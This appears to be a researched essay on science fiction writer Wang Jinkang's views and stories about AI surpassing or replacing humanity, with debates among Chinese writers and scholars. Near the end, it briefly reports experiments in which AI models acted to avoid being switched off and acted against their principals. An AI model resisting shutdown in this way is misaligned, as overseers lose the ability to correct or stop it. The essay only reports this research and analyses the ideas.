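# Wang Jinkang's public remarks on artificial intelligence and humanity's future

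## Who Wang Jinkang is and where he has spoken about AI

Wang Jinkang (王晋康, born 1948) is a Chinese petroleum engineer who became a science fiction writer in his forties. Since 1993 he has written stories in which people are surpassed by beings they created: humans with computers in their brains, a robot that wants to live, clones, an athlete carrying leopard genes. Chinese critics usually rank him with Liu Cixin, the author of *The Three-Body Problem*, and Han Song among the leading writers of his generation. In interviews and essays, he has also commented on machine intelligence and on where science is taking the human species. Those comments are scattered and mostly short, and distinguishing them from his characters' words takes some care.

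### From the oilfield to science fiction

Wang comes from Nanyang, a city in Henan province. He left high school in 1966, as the Cultural Revolution began, and spent several years in a rural commune before working in an iron foundry and a diesel engine plant, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wang Jinkang*. In 1978 he entered Xi'an Jiaotong University to study engineering. He lists his past jobs as farmer, miner, woodworker and design engineer in *Spotlight on*, a July 2024 interview in the American science fiction magazine Locus. At the Nanyang oilfield he led the development of a chassis for desert well-repair rigs that was the first of its kind made in China and won a ministry-level prize, according to Liu Cixin (刘慈欣, 2026) in *刘慈欣人民日报撰文谈王晋康*, an essay on Wang for the *People's Daily*.

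Wang's writing began with a story he made up for his ten-year-old son in 1992. The boy often told him that the day's story was bad, but this time he asked whether Wang had read it somewhere. Wang wrote it down in two days and mailed it to *Science Fiction World* (科幻世界), a magazine he had come across at a street stall. The anecdote comes from *The 3 Generals of Chinese Sci-Fi* (2012), Echo Zhao's profile of Wang, Liu and Han in The World of Chinese. *Science Fiction World* published the story in May 1993 as "Adam's Return" (亚当回归). It follows an astronaut who comes back to Earth after 202 years and finds that people now carry an artificial "second intelligence" (第二智能) in their brains.

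Wang soon won prizes, above all the Galaxy Award (银河奖), China's main science fiction prize. Counts of his Galaxy Awards vary by source and date. CUHK's *Wang Jinkang*, a short biography from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, lists ten. In *科学 理性 哲学*, the literary scholar Xu Yanli (徐彦利, 2022) counts fourteen, along with 91 short and medium-length stories and more than five million characters of published work. Xu also wrote that Wang had retired, with a 2019 novel as his farewell, but he had not. In March 2026 his novel *行歌三叠*, about a superintelligent AI that looks after humanity, took first place for novels in a science fiction contest, as Peng Chao (彭超, 2026) reports in *当AI安排好一切，人类会幸福吗*.

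### Why reporters ask novelists about AI

Chinese science fiction nearly came to a halt in the late 1980s, and Wang told Locus that his generation rebuilt it almost from scratch while society paid little attention. Song Mingwei (宋明煒, 2016) writes in *再現「不可見」之物* that literary critics first took an interest in 2010. That year, the young writer Fei Dao told an academic conference that the genre was like a lonely army lying in ambush, which might one day charge out and change everything or might die off unnoticed. Wang was more hopeful in a lecture at his old university the same year, saying that a single hit by a Chinese author would give the genre a bright future.

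Liu began serialising *The Three-Body Problem* in 2006, and the trilogy had already sold about 500,000 copies in China by 2011. The novel's English translation won the 2015 Hugo Award for best novel, the first Hugo for an Asian novel. The prize gave science fiction writers a standing with the general press that they had not had before. *Science fiction's new golden age in China*, Cheung's report for the *South China Morning Post*, calls the genre little known in China before the prize, which seems a little strong given the sales. The trilogy is now available in 45 languages and has sold over 6.5 million printed copies abroad.

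AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go, arrived a few months after the Hugo. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. There are about 10^170 possible positions, more than there are atoms in the universe, so no computer can check them all. Computers had mastered chess in the 1990s, but many people still regarded Go as the last fortress of human intellect.

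The AI researcher Yu Kai explained AlphaGo's method in *余凯：具有决策能力的人工智能将改变世界* (2016). AlphaGo learned by reinforcement, adjusting its play according to whether it went on to win. At every turn, it needed a value function to estimate how good a position was and a policy function to propose a move. Both functions are hard to write down for Go because one misplaced stone can lose a game while barely changing how the board looks. Google's programmers used deep neural networks for both and let the program improve by playing against itself.

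AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 between 9 and 15 March 2016. An upgraded version, playing online as Master, then won sixty fast games in a row against Chinese, Japanese and Korean professionals. In May 2017, the program beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2026) describes a consensus among Go players that the program had passed the best human professionals. *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭* (2017), a news report in a Chinese science journal, says the public was betting on the machine even before the Wuzhen games.

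Southern Weekend's *Matthew Jackson* (2025) traces the steady run of questions about whether AI will replace humans back to the Lee match. The question therefore became a public one in China within a year of science fiction writers becoming public figures, and they had been writing about it for decades. This may be why reporters and convention organisers turned to them, but that is an inference from the timing. At a forum run by the China Research Institute for Science Popularization in March 2026, the investor Mi Lei began by asking Liu Cixin whether handing brainwork to AI is evolution or degeneration, and whether AI will make humans obsolete. The exchange opens *现实的引力与想象的边界* (米磊, 刘慈欣 et al., 2026). In October the *People's Daily* also asked Liu about AI, on the sidelines of the Galaxy Awards (Chen, 2026, *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*). Wang's answers are harder to find.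 Liu is more famous, so he may well draw most of these questions.

### Core science fiction and philosophical science fiction

Wang has a worked-out view of what a science fiction story is for, which he explained in his 2011 essay *漫谈核心科幻* (roughly "Notes on core science fiction"). That view is relevant to how seriously readers can take his stories as thinking about technology.

He begins by refusing to define science fiction, arguing that it is a fuzzy set, a collection whose members belong to varying degrees. It overlaps at the edges with fantasy, detective stories and literary fiction. He calls works with a degree of membership above about 0.8 core science fiction (核心科幻). These works have three features. They draw beauty from the system of science itself, with nature as a kind of hidden author. They treat unreal events in a rational and scientific spirit. They also use devices that other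 fiction lacks, such as an original scientific premise or humanity as a whole as the protagonist, while keeping their scientific knowledge basically correct.

The category is close to "hard" science fiction but not identical to it. It includes Walter Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, a novel about monks after a nuclear war, but excludes *1984*, *Slaughterhouse-Five* and most of Han Song's work. Wang insists that he isn't judging quality, though he thinks science fiction would merge into neighbouring genres without a foundation of core works.

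Wang puts the most emphasis on the premise (科幻构思), for which he gives three tests. First, it should be new and logically consistent. Second, the plot should depend on it. His example is a story by He Hongwei in which a girl loves two men "at once", the way a computer shares its time between tasks. Wang contrasts this with another of He's stories, built around an invented branch of mathematics that could be removed without harming the plot. The third test, which he admits is demanding, is that present scientific knowledge must not refute the premise, though it may never be confirmed.

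A story that passes all three is close to a thought experiment. The author assumes something that science does not rule out and works through what would follow for the human species. Wang's own example is "Song of Life" (生命之歌), which assumes that the drive to survive is a digital pattern stored in DNA. Requiring a premise that science does not rule out constrains the writer, but it is weak evidence that the premise is true, since many things that science has not refuted are false. Wang himself writes that science fiction is literature and not science, and he told The World of Chinese that it "is not about predicting the future but about opening our minds."

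Others call Wang's work "philosophical science fiction". He accepted the term in the Locus interview, defining it as fiction that brings out the shock inherent in science and dwells on what technology does to human life. He also said that he usually starts from an idea and organises the story and characters afterwards. Zhao Haihong (赵海虹), in *王晋康*, calls him the thinker, or "sage", of Chinese science fiction. Liu cites Wang's remark that young writers look at the future from the future, middle-aged writers look at it from the present, and he looks at it from history.

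### The record of his remarks

Wang's latest known comment on AI dates from 25 November 2026, the day after his 78th birthday. The source is *科幻作家王晋康说AI将冲击百万影视人*, a short text by reporters Zhang Ru and Shi Yihe (张茹, 时一禾, 2026) that accompanied a video on the Sina news site. The table lists it with the other dated occasions when he discussed AI or humanity's future in his own voice.

| Date | Outlet and setting | Form | Subject |
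|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Prologue to his novel *Humanoid* (类人) | Wang's own text, quoted in a later profile | What his imagined safeguards are for |
| October 2008 (online copy) | Essay revisiting his novel *生死平衡* in the light of the SARS epidemic | Wang's own text | Medicine and human evolution |
| May 2011, online December 2012 | The World of Chinese, profile by Echo Zhao | Direct quotations in a reporter's article, in English | Computers and human intelligence |
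| June 2011 | Wang's essay on core science fiction | Wang's own text, complete | Mainly craft, with a passage on the survival drive |
| November 2023 | *Cultures of Science*, an academic journal, interview by Liu Bing | Interview, five pages | His fiction, including bioethics and cosmic questions |
| July 2024 | Locus, after a Hugo nomination | Questions and answers, in English | Hopes and fears for the future; nothing on AI |
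| 25 November 2026 | Zhang and Shi, for the news outlet 顶端新闻 | Reporters' paraphrase | AI and screenwriting |

Other sources concern only how he writes. They include a May 2015 article on a Chinese writers' website, an August 2020 conversation with Xu, and Wang's 2023 newspaper piece *以润物细无声方式浇灌科学之树*, which repeats much of the 2011 essay.

The two items that deal most directly with AI, from 2011 and 2026, are also among the weakest records of what Wang said. The 2011 profile quotes him, but it mixes his opinions with lines from his fiction and presents a passage from his story "Beekeeper" (养蜂人) as something Wang himself envisions. It also quotes him as saying that "If a technological theory can't be proven, it should be disproven", which is close to the reverse of what he wrote in his essay from the same spring, where a premise may stand as long as nobody has refuted it. This is probably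 a translation error. The gist of the profile's quotations is likely sound, but their exact wording is not reliable enough to support an argument. The 2026 text contains only a few lines of summary and no quotations, so it records neither his reasons nor the exact question.

Searches in Chinese for Wang's name with AlphaGo, with artificial intelligence and with the China Science Fiction Convention found no comment by him on the AlphaGo matches of 2016 and 2017. This is weak evidence that he made none, because local media often report only a sentence or two of what writers say at award ceremonies and conventions, and the pages disappear. He may also have spoken about ChatGPT, DeepSeek or machine consciousness at events such as the Chinese Nebula Awards (星云奖) or the Asia-Pacific science fiction convention. There is no dated remark from 2025, and the only one from 2026 is his remark about screenwriting.

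The most likely places to find a longer statement are Liu Bing's interview and Wang's collected works, published in 21 volumes in 2023. Twenty volumes are fiction and one holds his essays. Xu counts eighteen such pieces up to 2019.

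## Whether machines can surpass humans and become conscious

Wang's clearest remark about AI surpassing people concerns only one profession, screenwriting. Zhang and Shi reported on 25 November 2026 that Wang, discussing AI-generated short dramas, said he would rather see AI create a big science fiction series. He added that as the technology matures, AI may have a chance to overtake human screenwriters in the next five to ten years, and that the several million people working in film and television will feel a considerable shock.

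In this paraphrase the overtaking is only possible, while the shock to jobs is certain. That may be loose summarising by the reporters. It does make sense, though, because a program that writes slightly worse scripts for almost nothing could still cost writers their work. Written out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. AI technology is steadily maturing. (Wang states this.)
2. Writing a good screenplay takes only abilities that such a technology can acquire. (Unstated.)
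3. The improvement will take five to ten years, and not fifty. (Wang gives the figure without a reason for it.)
4. Studios will use whatever writes better or more cheaply. (Unstated, but the shock to jobs depends on it.)

The 2011 profile in The World of Chinese also quotes Wang on computers and human intelligence, but its English wording is too imprecise to supply the missing premises.

Most of the disagreement is about whether a machine can acquire everything a writer needs. According to the Berggruen Institute's *when sci fi meets brain science*, the novelist Baoshu (宝树) held in 2020 that AI at its present stage could not replace humans in writing science fiction, because its stories overused scientific jargon and were full of loopholes. A better program might not have these faults of craft, and Baoshu was judging only the programs of the time, so he and Wang could both be right.

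### What others made of AlphaGo

Wang is not known to have commented on AlphaGo, so it is impossible to say whether the matches, or the language models that followed, changed his mind. His fiction had included the idea of machines overtaking people for twenty years by then.

Other Chinese writers quickly drew large conclusions from AlphaGo. *奇点降临* ("The singularity arrives"), a 2016 essay in the journal 科技导报, recalls that the Go champions Nie Weiping and Ke Jie had predicted an easy win for Lee Sedol, and that Lee had said losing even one game would count as failure. The essay defines the singularity as the moment when a program can produce a program stronger than itself. It argues that deep learning had come close to that point or passed it, and calls AlphaGo a brand-new species that keeps evolving by itself. This was an exaggeration in 2016, since AlphaGo improved only at Go and people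 had designed its learning method.

Liu Cixin was more cautious. In his novel *The Dark Forest*, the second volume of the *Three-Body* trilogy, AI two centuries from now still can't manage a person's finances. *听刘慈欣郝景芳畅想AI时代*, by Li Sikun (李司坤), reports a webcast, apparently from November 2017, in which Liu said that the media had greatly exaggerated the near-term effects of AI and that human-level AI was still very far off. He also said people might be underestimating the long-term effects, since a machine as intelligent as humans could overturn every part of society. Chen reports that by October 2026 he was telling the *People's Daily* that human intelligence has a ceiling and that evolution prepared people for the Earth, not for the universe.

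### "Song of Life"

Wang makes a much fuller argument about machines surpassing humans in his fiction than in his public remarks. The best example is "Song of Life" (生命之歌, 1995), whose plot Liu Weiping (柳伟平) summarises in *惊奇·忧思·法自然* (2021), a study of Wang's view of technology.

A life scientist, Kong Zhaoren, exhausts himself building Yuanyuan, a robot that can grow up by itself. He discovers to his horror that a robot with a survival drive (生存欲望) becomes far more capable than any human, and that such robots would replace humanity completely if people let them develop. So he stops Yuanyuan's mind and body from developing past the age of five. His son-in-law insists on continuing the research and deciphers the code of life. Yuanyuan's mind recovers, and the robot sets out to awaken the survival drive in all other robots. Kong's daughter then picks up her father's gun to kill the robot she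 regards as her little brother, hoping to delay the robots' arrival by a century or two and give human civilisation time to prepare.

Zhao Haihong reads the story as a companion to "Adam's Return". Both start from the question of how the old kind of human should face the new kind about to replace it. The astronaut in the earlier story accepts a brain implant, while Kong's daughter resists, even though, in Zhao's reading, humanity may be bound to become obsolete anyway.

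Wang's best-documented comment on the story is in his 2011 essay, where he claimed only that science had not refuted the story's DNA premise. He is just as careful in the afterword to his 2019 novel *宇宙晶卵*, which Liu Weiping quotes, where he says that the book's exotic vacuums and method of space travel are science fiction premises, not scientific knowledge.

Wang claimed more for his 1997 medical novel *生死平衡*. Zhao quotes him as saying that he wanted the book's trend of thought to be correct, without being tied to exact medical detail. He may feel the same way about "Song of Life", accepting its general direction without the DNA details, but he is not known to have said so. The "century or two" is also a character's hope, so it would be a mistake to read it as Wang's forecast.

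### The argument inside the story

The story's reasoning looks roughly like this:

1. The survival drive of living things is a pattern of information stored in DNA. (Wang names this as the premise.)
2. The same pattern would have the same effect in a machine. (Unstated.)
3. Robots have natural advantages that humans cannot match, and the drive leads them to use those advantages. (The plot implies this.)
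4. Two kinds of being that both want to survive and multiply cannot share first place for long. (Unstated.)

If all four hold, robots with the drive will replace humans.

The premise about DNA is biologically doubtful. Hunger, pain, fear and much else keep animals alive, and biologists know of no single sequence that codes for wanting to live. This weakens the argument less than it might seem, because the argument requires only some physical basis for the drive that a machine could share. Zhao considers this feature new in Chinese science fiction and sees in it a firm materialism that explains life without the supernatural.

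A materialist who thinks machines could be conscious still has to show that consciousness does not depend on a particular material. In *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*, the philosophers Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (王晓阳, 马迅) rely on functionalism and multiple realizability for this. Functionalism defines a mental state by how it connects inputs, other mental states and behaviour. Pain, for example, is whatever state injury normally causes and that makes a creature withdraw and complain. Multiple realizability is the thesis that different materials can play the same role, so that silicon might do what neurons do. Together these would make machine consciousness possible in principle. Materialists who think that experience depends on the chemistry of living cells will reject this conclusion.

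Wang Xiaoyang and Ma also argue that general AI of the ChatGPT kind is impossible in principle. Their paper is therefore open to conscious machines while denying machines general intelligence, a reminder that the two questions have separate answers. "Song of Life" runs three claims together:

- **Machines can be more capable than humans.** In the story this ability arrives with the survival drive, but Wang didn't always link the two. In another story, "一生的故事" (roughly "The story of a life"), computers three hundred years from now are far more intelligent than people and serve them loyally, with no attempt to rule.
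- **Machines can be conscious.** The plot needs a robot that acts to preserve itself and its kind. Whether Yuanyuan feels anything makes no difference to the danger. A bacterium swims away from poison, and few people suppose that it minds.
- **Machines can want to survive.** This is the claim that turns a clever robot into a rival. It can mean a felt wish, or only behaviour that reliably keeps the machine running, and the danger requires only the behaviour.

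No dated remark by Wang on machine consciousness has surfaced so far. His closest fictional treatment of the subject is probably "Beekeeper" (养蜂人, 1999), in which a young scientist kills himself after several visits to a beekeeper and leaves the message "don't wake the bees". Zhao reads the scientist as a bee that has woken up. The scientist may have realised that a superior intelligence, the computer network, stands above humanity as the hive stands above the bee. The story draws on holism, the view that a whole can have properties that none of its parts have. If that applies to minds, a network might have a mind that nobody designed and that no single computer contains. The story raises this possibility but gives no reason to believe it.

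### Yu Hai's objection

In July 2017, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Homo Deus*, told an audience in Beijing that the organic human species would gradually come to an end and that people now alive would see inorganic beings move to Mars. Two days later, an engineer asked the scholar Yu Hai (于海) about this at a public discussion. The Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017) printed Yu's answer, which was the most direct Chinese reply to this kind of story.

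Yu agreed with Harari that every intelligent machine so far has intellect and no consciousness. But he said the prediction that such machines will end humanity is invalid unless they are conscious, which Harari assumes when he needs to prove it.

Yu conceded that machines can apparently take over all of people's intellectual work and can learn to predict what people like. But he said they cannot understand why people feel joy or anger, why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*, or what faith is. In his view, algorithms may beat most people, whose habits are largely routine, but never the few creative people who make the rules that algorithms follow.

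Wang's forecast about screenwriters is awkward for Yu, since screenwriters need to know what will make an audience laugh or cry. If AI does overtake human writers by the mid-2030s, either predicting people's reactions is enough to write well, or machines will have come to understand people in the way Yu thought impossible. Yu could accept the first explanation and keep his view of consciousness, but his remark about *Hamlet* would then matter much less in practice.

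Wang's main argument depends on the unstated premise that only a conscious being could put an end to humanity. This looks false, since the smallpox virus, which drives the plot of his novel *十字*, killed hundreds of millions of people without being conscious. Lin Longnian (林龙年), another speaker at the same event, said that if people built a conscious robot and made the survival of its own body its goal, it would use all its abilities to stay alive. But the robot in his example would do so because of its goal, and a robot without consciousness could have the same goal.

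Yu's argument is stronger if the question is who comes after humanity. A virus can wipe out a species but cannot take that species' place and decide its own future. Liu Cixin said in the October 2026 interview that the future of Earth's civilisation may not belong to humans but is "still meaningful". If the machines that inherit it feel nothing, it is hard to see who it would be meaningful to. Consciousness therefore matters much more to whether replacement would be a loss than to whether it could happen.

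As a fallback, Yu said that although nobody yet knows whether giving a machine a "heart" is technically possible, he trusted future people not to let their creations destroy humanity. In "Song of Life" the father shows this restraint, but his son-in-law undoes it. The plot isn't evidence of how real scientists would behave, but it illustrates how one determined researcher could defeat the restraint Yu was counting on.

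### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The claim about capability now has strong support. At the 2017 discussion, the Fudan University computer scientist Wei Hui (危辉) explained why he thought human intelligence was far ahead. He said a computer could solve the equations for the old puzzle about a cage of chickens and rabbits with ten heads and thirty legs, but would break down if the problem was put in ordinary words. A Chinese program had just scored 105 out of 150 on the mathematics paper of the college entrance exam, and Wei blamed the lost marks on word problems. He attributed AlphaGo's success to three unusual features of Go: a tidy and finite board, exact rules, and a large stock of recorded games.

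Language models have since overcome the trouble with prose. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They read the problems in ordinary language and wrote full proofs. Their scores were high enough for a gold medal, which about one in ten human contestants won.

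Wei could still answer that mathematics, like Go, has exact rules, and that a computer can check a proof line by line. Nobody can check a screenplay that way, so the Olympiad results only indirectly support Wang's forecast about writers. They count more clearly against the order of events in "Song of Life", where the survival drive comes first and superior ability follows, because the models outscored most of the contestants without needing to be given such a drive.

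The Olympiad results have no bearing on consciousness, because the proofs would be equally valid whether or not the systems felt anything. Research on consciousness is much less advanced. Lin Zuoquan (林作铨) of Peking University, in *人工意识* (2025), calls consciousness an unsolved puzzle. He describes it as awareness of oneself and the world together with subjective experience, such as the sourness of a lemon, which no physical description fully conveys. He also mentions surveys in which the public generally thought chatbots were conscious and experts generally thought they were not. The expert view deserves more weight, since a chatbot trained on human writing will talk like someone with feelings whether it has any or not. But without an agreed theory, the experts have no test to settle the question and are also relying on judgement.

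Lin asks separately whether AI is conscious now, whether it soon could be, and whether it might have a kind of consciousness unlike the human one. Yu's examples of literature and faith concern only the human kind. Wei suspected that consciousness is a property of the whole brain that scientists may not be able to explain by studying its parts separately. If so, engineers may find it hard to build consciousness on purpose and hard to rule it out in a system they have already built.

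On the survival drive, experiments since 2025 have found that some models will act to keep people from switching them off, at least in staged scenarios. This is evidence of how the models behave, and it leaves open whether they feel any wish to survive.

Science fiction itself may be part of the explanation. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic followed up its research on "agentic misalignment", in which AI agents act against the interests of the people they work for. *AI时代，科幻正从“描述未来”走向“塑造未来”* (2026), a commentary on the news site 光明网, reports the company's finding that models very likely learned some of their predictions about AI behaviour from stories about misaligned AI. The researchers tried to change those predictions by training models on fiction in which AI behaves ethically.

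The philosopher Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾) had already complained, in *阐释的偏差*, that science fiction films misrepresent AI and give the public needless hopes and fears. If Anthropic is right, the stories also affect the machines, and a model could pick up something like Yuanyuan's survival drive by reading about robots that have one. In Wang's story the drive comes from DNA, and Lin Longnian imagined an engineer setting it as a goal, but neither considered that a machine might learn it from books.

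## How humans might be replaced and what limits Wang would set

In "Song of Life", a hostile robot threatens humanity's place. Elsewhere in Wang's fiction, humans hand their place to computers that look after them, accept implants that turn them into something else, or rewrite their own genes. A species loses its place when it stops deciding its own future, even if its members are alive and comfortable.

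### What Wang hopes and fears

In July 2024 Locus asked Wang whether his story "Seeds of Mercury" (水星播种) reflected his hopes or fears for the future. In the story, a scientist makes tiny metal creatures. Her heir and a disabled billionaire, Mr. Hong, release them into lakes of liquid metal on Mercury, where they evolve into a civilisation. Wang said the story perhaps reflected his hopes, because he celebrates love among humans and would like it to extend to other civilisations, so that humanity no longer feels lonely. He also recalled that his grandson, who had only just learned to speak, saw a cow slaughtered and cried out "knife, kill, pitiful". Wang took this as confirmation of the old Chinese saying that human nature is good at its core, though the anecdote is weak evidence because the person slaughtering the cow was also human.

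Wang said he feared a thousand-year dark age in which religion ravages science, and he pointed out that science revives at the end of the story. His worry here was too little science rather than too much. But he was answering a question about one story, and AI never came up, so his answer doesn't show that he is relaxed about technology.

It does fit his other statements. In his 2011 essay he wrote that core science fiction is well suited to showing how technology estranges people from their original nature. But he also wrote that the genre's criticism of science rests on a devout faith in it. At a forum in late 2025, he said that humanity has only one shared system of science and that Chinese science fiction should promote the scientific worldview, as Wang Wenjie (王文洁, 2026) reported in *科幻创作如何讲好中国故事*.

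Liu Bing praised Wang's fiction for showing society a wider range of possible futures, according to Hu Sile (呼思乐, 2016) in *"老王"的科幻长征*. Liu interviewed Wang about bioethics and other subjects in 2023.

### Machines that look after people

In "A Life's Story" (一生的故事), loyal computers eventually leave people revered but useless, "puppets and idiot emperors" in Liu Weiping's summary. In the similar setting of "Sunday Virus" (星期日病毒), technology does every chore, people become idle, and human evolution stops.

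Wang returned to the idea in *行歌三叠*, the novel that won a prize in March 2026. Its superintelligence, "Big Mother" (大妈妈), keeps people comfortable until they have nothing to strive for. The hero, Ge Liang, travels back three hundred years, but a fault in the machine leaves him a "quantum ghost" who can watch the world but not touch it. Big Mother offers to take him home and rebuild him, but he refuses because he would lose his memories of loving his wife. When a road accident is about to kill his son, Ge re-forms his body by force of will and saves him.

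Peng concludes from this that civilisation needs free will and love to survive. The scene may well be moving, but it deals with one family's emergency and does not show how a whole population that has forgotten how to run things would learn again. No comment by Wang on the novel has been found.

Liu Cixin took up the same problem at the March 2026 forum, in reply to Mi Lei's question about handing brainwork to AI. He said people would start by giving AI repetitive and unimportant tasks, then more important decisions, and finally let it run most of society. He called this a road of no return. If people asked for their powers back, AI might return them, but by then people might not want them or be able to use them. Asking whether this is evolution or degeneration would no longer mean much, because the agent of civilisation would have changed.

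Liu's position is bleaker than Wang's stories in one respect. In "A Life's Story" and "Sunday Virus", the problem is that people lose their drive, which suggests that people who stayed energetic might keep their place. Liu said that even an enterprising and inventive humanity would gain nothing from those qualities once it had lost control of the world.

The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan disagreed with him at the forum. He argued that technology has always made up for human defects, as machines did for weak muscles and vehicles did for slow legs, and as AI now does for limited memory and intelligence. He did not believe AI would replace humans, whose niche would be curiosity, imagination and the creativity that comes from them. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, replied that earlier tools still needed a person to use them, while AI agents can do the person's job.

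Zhou's experience of programming with AI is a small example of Liu's road. The AI wrote code faster than he could read it. He couldn't compete with it in making changes, so he left those to it as well. He expected programmers to keep handing over work, one reasonable step at a time, until they had handed over everything and could no longer write code. Zhang, though optimistic, also worried about where the next experts will come from if AI does the basic work that experts learn from.

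### The implant and its hundred days

In "Adam's Return", people change themselves by putting a second intelligence in their brains. As Zhao tells the story, Qian Renjie, the old scientist who invented the implant, is one of the few who refuse it. He hints to the returning astronaut, Wang Yadang (Yadang is Chinese for Adam), that only someone as intelligent as the new humans could overthrow them. Yadang accepts the operation as an act of resistance. Afterwards he decides that he and Qian had been ridiculous, like the last two old monkeys refusing to use fire.

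Qian had also laid down three rules for the implants. The second, as Liu Weiping describes it, requires the second intelligence to switch itself off after running for ten years and leave its carrier a fully natural human for at least 100 days. The carrier then decides whether to restart it. Liu Weiping calls this a regular return, meant to give people a chance to reflect and wake up. If the shutdown recurs every ten years, a carrier who always restarts as soon as possible spends a little under 3% of the time as a natural human.

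The rule makes sense if an implant might change what people value as well as how well they think. An enhanced person's saying he is glad of the implant proves little, because the implant may have made him glad. Under Qian's rule, the same person judges the implant without it. The shutdown is automatic, so the enhanced mind can't put it off, and the carrier stays natural unless he deliberately goes back to the implant.

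Yadang may have changed his mind because he saw a truth he had been too slow to see before, or because the implant changed whose side he was on. Either would feel like insight to him. If he spent 100 days without the implant and still agreed with his enhanced self, the first explanation would look more likely.

But the natural Yadang might remember concluding that resistance was pointless without being able to follow his enhanced self's reasons. Qian's rule relies on the judgment of the natural self, who is free of the enhanced self's possible bias but may not understand the question as the enhanced self does. Wang is not known to have commented on the rule, so he may have thought it a good safeguard or just a plausible thing for Qian to invent.

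The rule shuts down each implant after its own ten years, so people who had their operations at different times return to the natural state at different times, surrounded by enhanced neighbours, colleagues and employers. Nobody forces them to restart their implants, but if they stay natural, they may lose their work and most of their conversation.

This could leave every carrier worse off. Suppose an implant gives its carrier a benefit *s* that doesn't depend on what others do, such as better health, but also brings a loss of naturalness that the carrier values at *c*, and that a lone natural person among enhanced people suffers a disadvantage *e*. When everyone else is enhanced, restarting is worth *s − c* and staying natural is worth *−e*, so the carrier restarts whenever *c* is less than *s + e*. But a fully enhanced society is better off than a fully natural one only if *c* is less than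 *s*. If *c* lies between *s* and *s + e*, every carrier restarts, even though they would all have preferred a world without implants.

Each carrier's choice in that case is voluntary and well informed, yet nobody wanted the result. A rule that switched off all the implants at once and let people decide together would work better, but it would be dangerous because a society that depended on enhanced minds would have to manage without them for 100 days. The new humans, who would be more intelligent and in the majority, could presumably repeal either rule.

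Liu Cixin has a different doubt about implants. When Mi suggested that humans and AI would evolve together into a mixture of carbon and silicon, Liu said this was perhaps a way for humans to comfort themselves. He compared AI to a high-speed train that passes in an instant and keeps pulling away. Adding a small human part to something so far ahead would mean little. He also said that current brain–computer interfaces only turn patterns of brain waves into commands, which is a long way from exchanging memories. If he is right, a second intelligence would not keep humans in charge for long, even with a hundred days off.

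### Altered genes and manufactured people

The four "New Humans" novels, from the early 2000s, are mostly about biology. Deng Gen and Xie Yirong (邓艮, 谢一榕, 2021) compare them in *科技干预与人类困境*, a study of technological intervention in Wang's fiction:

- ***Leopard Man* (豹人).** A sprinter with cheetah genes runs 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then loses control under a full moon and kills his fiancée.
- ***Cancer Man* (癌人).** A company clones a girl, Hela, from cancer cells. Her body can regrow its parts, so organ dealers try to breed others like her as a supply.
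- ***Humanoid* (类人).** Factories build people from non-living matter. They look and think like anyone else but have no fingerprints. They may not marry or have children, and after a set period their owners may destroy them.
- ***Dolphin Man* (海豚人).** Radiation from a nearby supernova makes the land uninhabitable. Survivors give their descendants webbed feet for life at sea, and one scientist goes further and gives human intelligence to dolphins.

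Only *Dolphin Man* depicts something close to full replacement. In the other three books, the new humans are mostly victims, which raises the question of what ordinary people owe to those they make. The law gives the new humans little protection. In Zhao's account of the sprinter's story, the fiancée's cousin strangles the sprinter and stands trial for murder. The cousin's lawyer wins the case by arguing that the sprinter was not human, so the law on killing humans doesn't apply. The same reasoning would let the company harvest Hela's organs and the owners destroy their humanoids.

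In a line that Deng and Xie quote from *Leopard Man*, people's alienation passes a critical point when they move from repairing themselves to improving themselves. This limit rests on a distinction that is familiar in medical ethics but hard to apply. A vaccine, for example, gives a healthy body an ability it didn't have, yet few people think it makes anyone less human. The line comes from a novel, and Wang is not known to have defended it himself.

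### Following nature

Liu Weiping finds a single ethical position behind these stories, which he sums up with a phrase from the Daoist classic *Laozi*, 道法自然, roughly "the Way follows nature". In this view, technological progress is unstoppable, but it should preserve the diversity of species and the balance of nature. Where people can't manage to put nature first, they should at least put humanity as a whole before the individual.

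Some parts of this are more clearly Wang's own position than others. Liu Weiping takes the claim that progress is unstoppable from "Adam's Return". In his 2026 remark on screenwriters, Wang expects AI to advance, but he is discussing only one profession.

Natural balance has better support, at least in medicine. A doctor in the novel *生死平衡* argues that drugs that fight germs directly leave the immune system idle and make the germs stronger, so disease eventually breaks out with more force. Wang himself endorsed the general direction of this thinking.

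The harshest view attributed to Wang, that God cares only for the group and not for the individual, has the weakest support. Liu Weiping and Zhao both present it as his belief, but they take it from his novel *Cross* (十字). Liu Weiping also writes that Wang admits to thinking about development more from humanity's standpoint than from nature's, but gives no source.

The appeal to nature also fails to cover some risks from AI. According to a line in the novel *逃出母宇宙*, the safest course is to leave the web of life as it is, because evolution has succeeded at least once. That is a sensible reason for caution about altered seeds or viruses, though evolution also produced smallpox. But it doesn't count against the computers in "A Life's Story", which could keep every forest intact while people forgot how to govern themselves; only the concern for humanity as a whole would.

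### Limits on something nobody can stop

A character in *Humanoid* argues for limits even if progress is unstoppable, in a passage Liu Cixin quoted in a newspaper tribute to Wang in April 2023. The character agrees that people will one day abandon the laws on humanoids, just as water on a mountain always ends up in the valley, but says people should still build some dykes so that the water flows more gently, or it may cause a disaster.

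This is consistent, because a law that fails to change where a technology ends up can still change how fast it arrives and how many people it hurts on the way. The doctor's argument in *生死平衡* also uses water, but there the danger is a high dyke that holds everything back until it bursts. Together, the two passages favour slowing and channelling over prohibition, though both come from novels, and no remark by Wang himself on the point has turned up.

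Slowing things down is only useful if people do something with the time, and it works badly against the kind of loss that Liu Cixin described at the forum. A society that has lost the skill of running itself can't get it back by repealing a law, so the limit has to come before people become dependent. Qian's hundred days are an attempt at this, since they make people practise living without the implant, but it is doubtful that 100 days in ten years would preserve a difficult skill.

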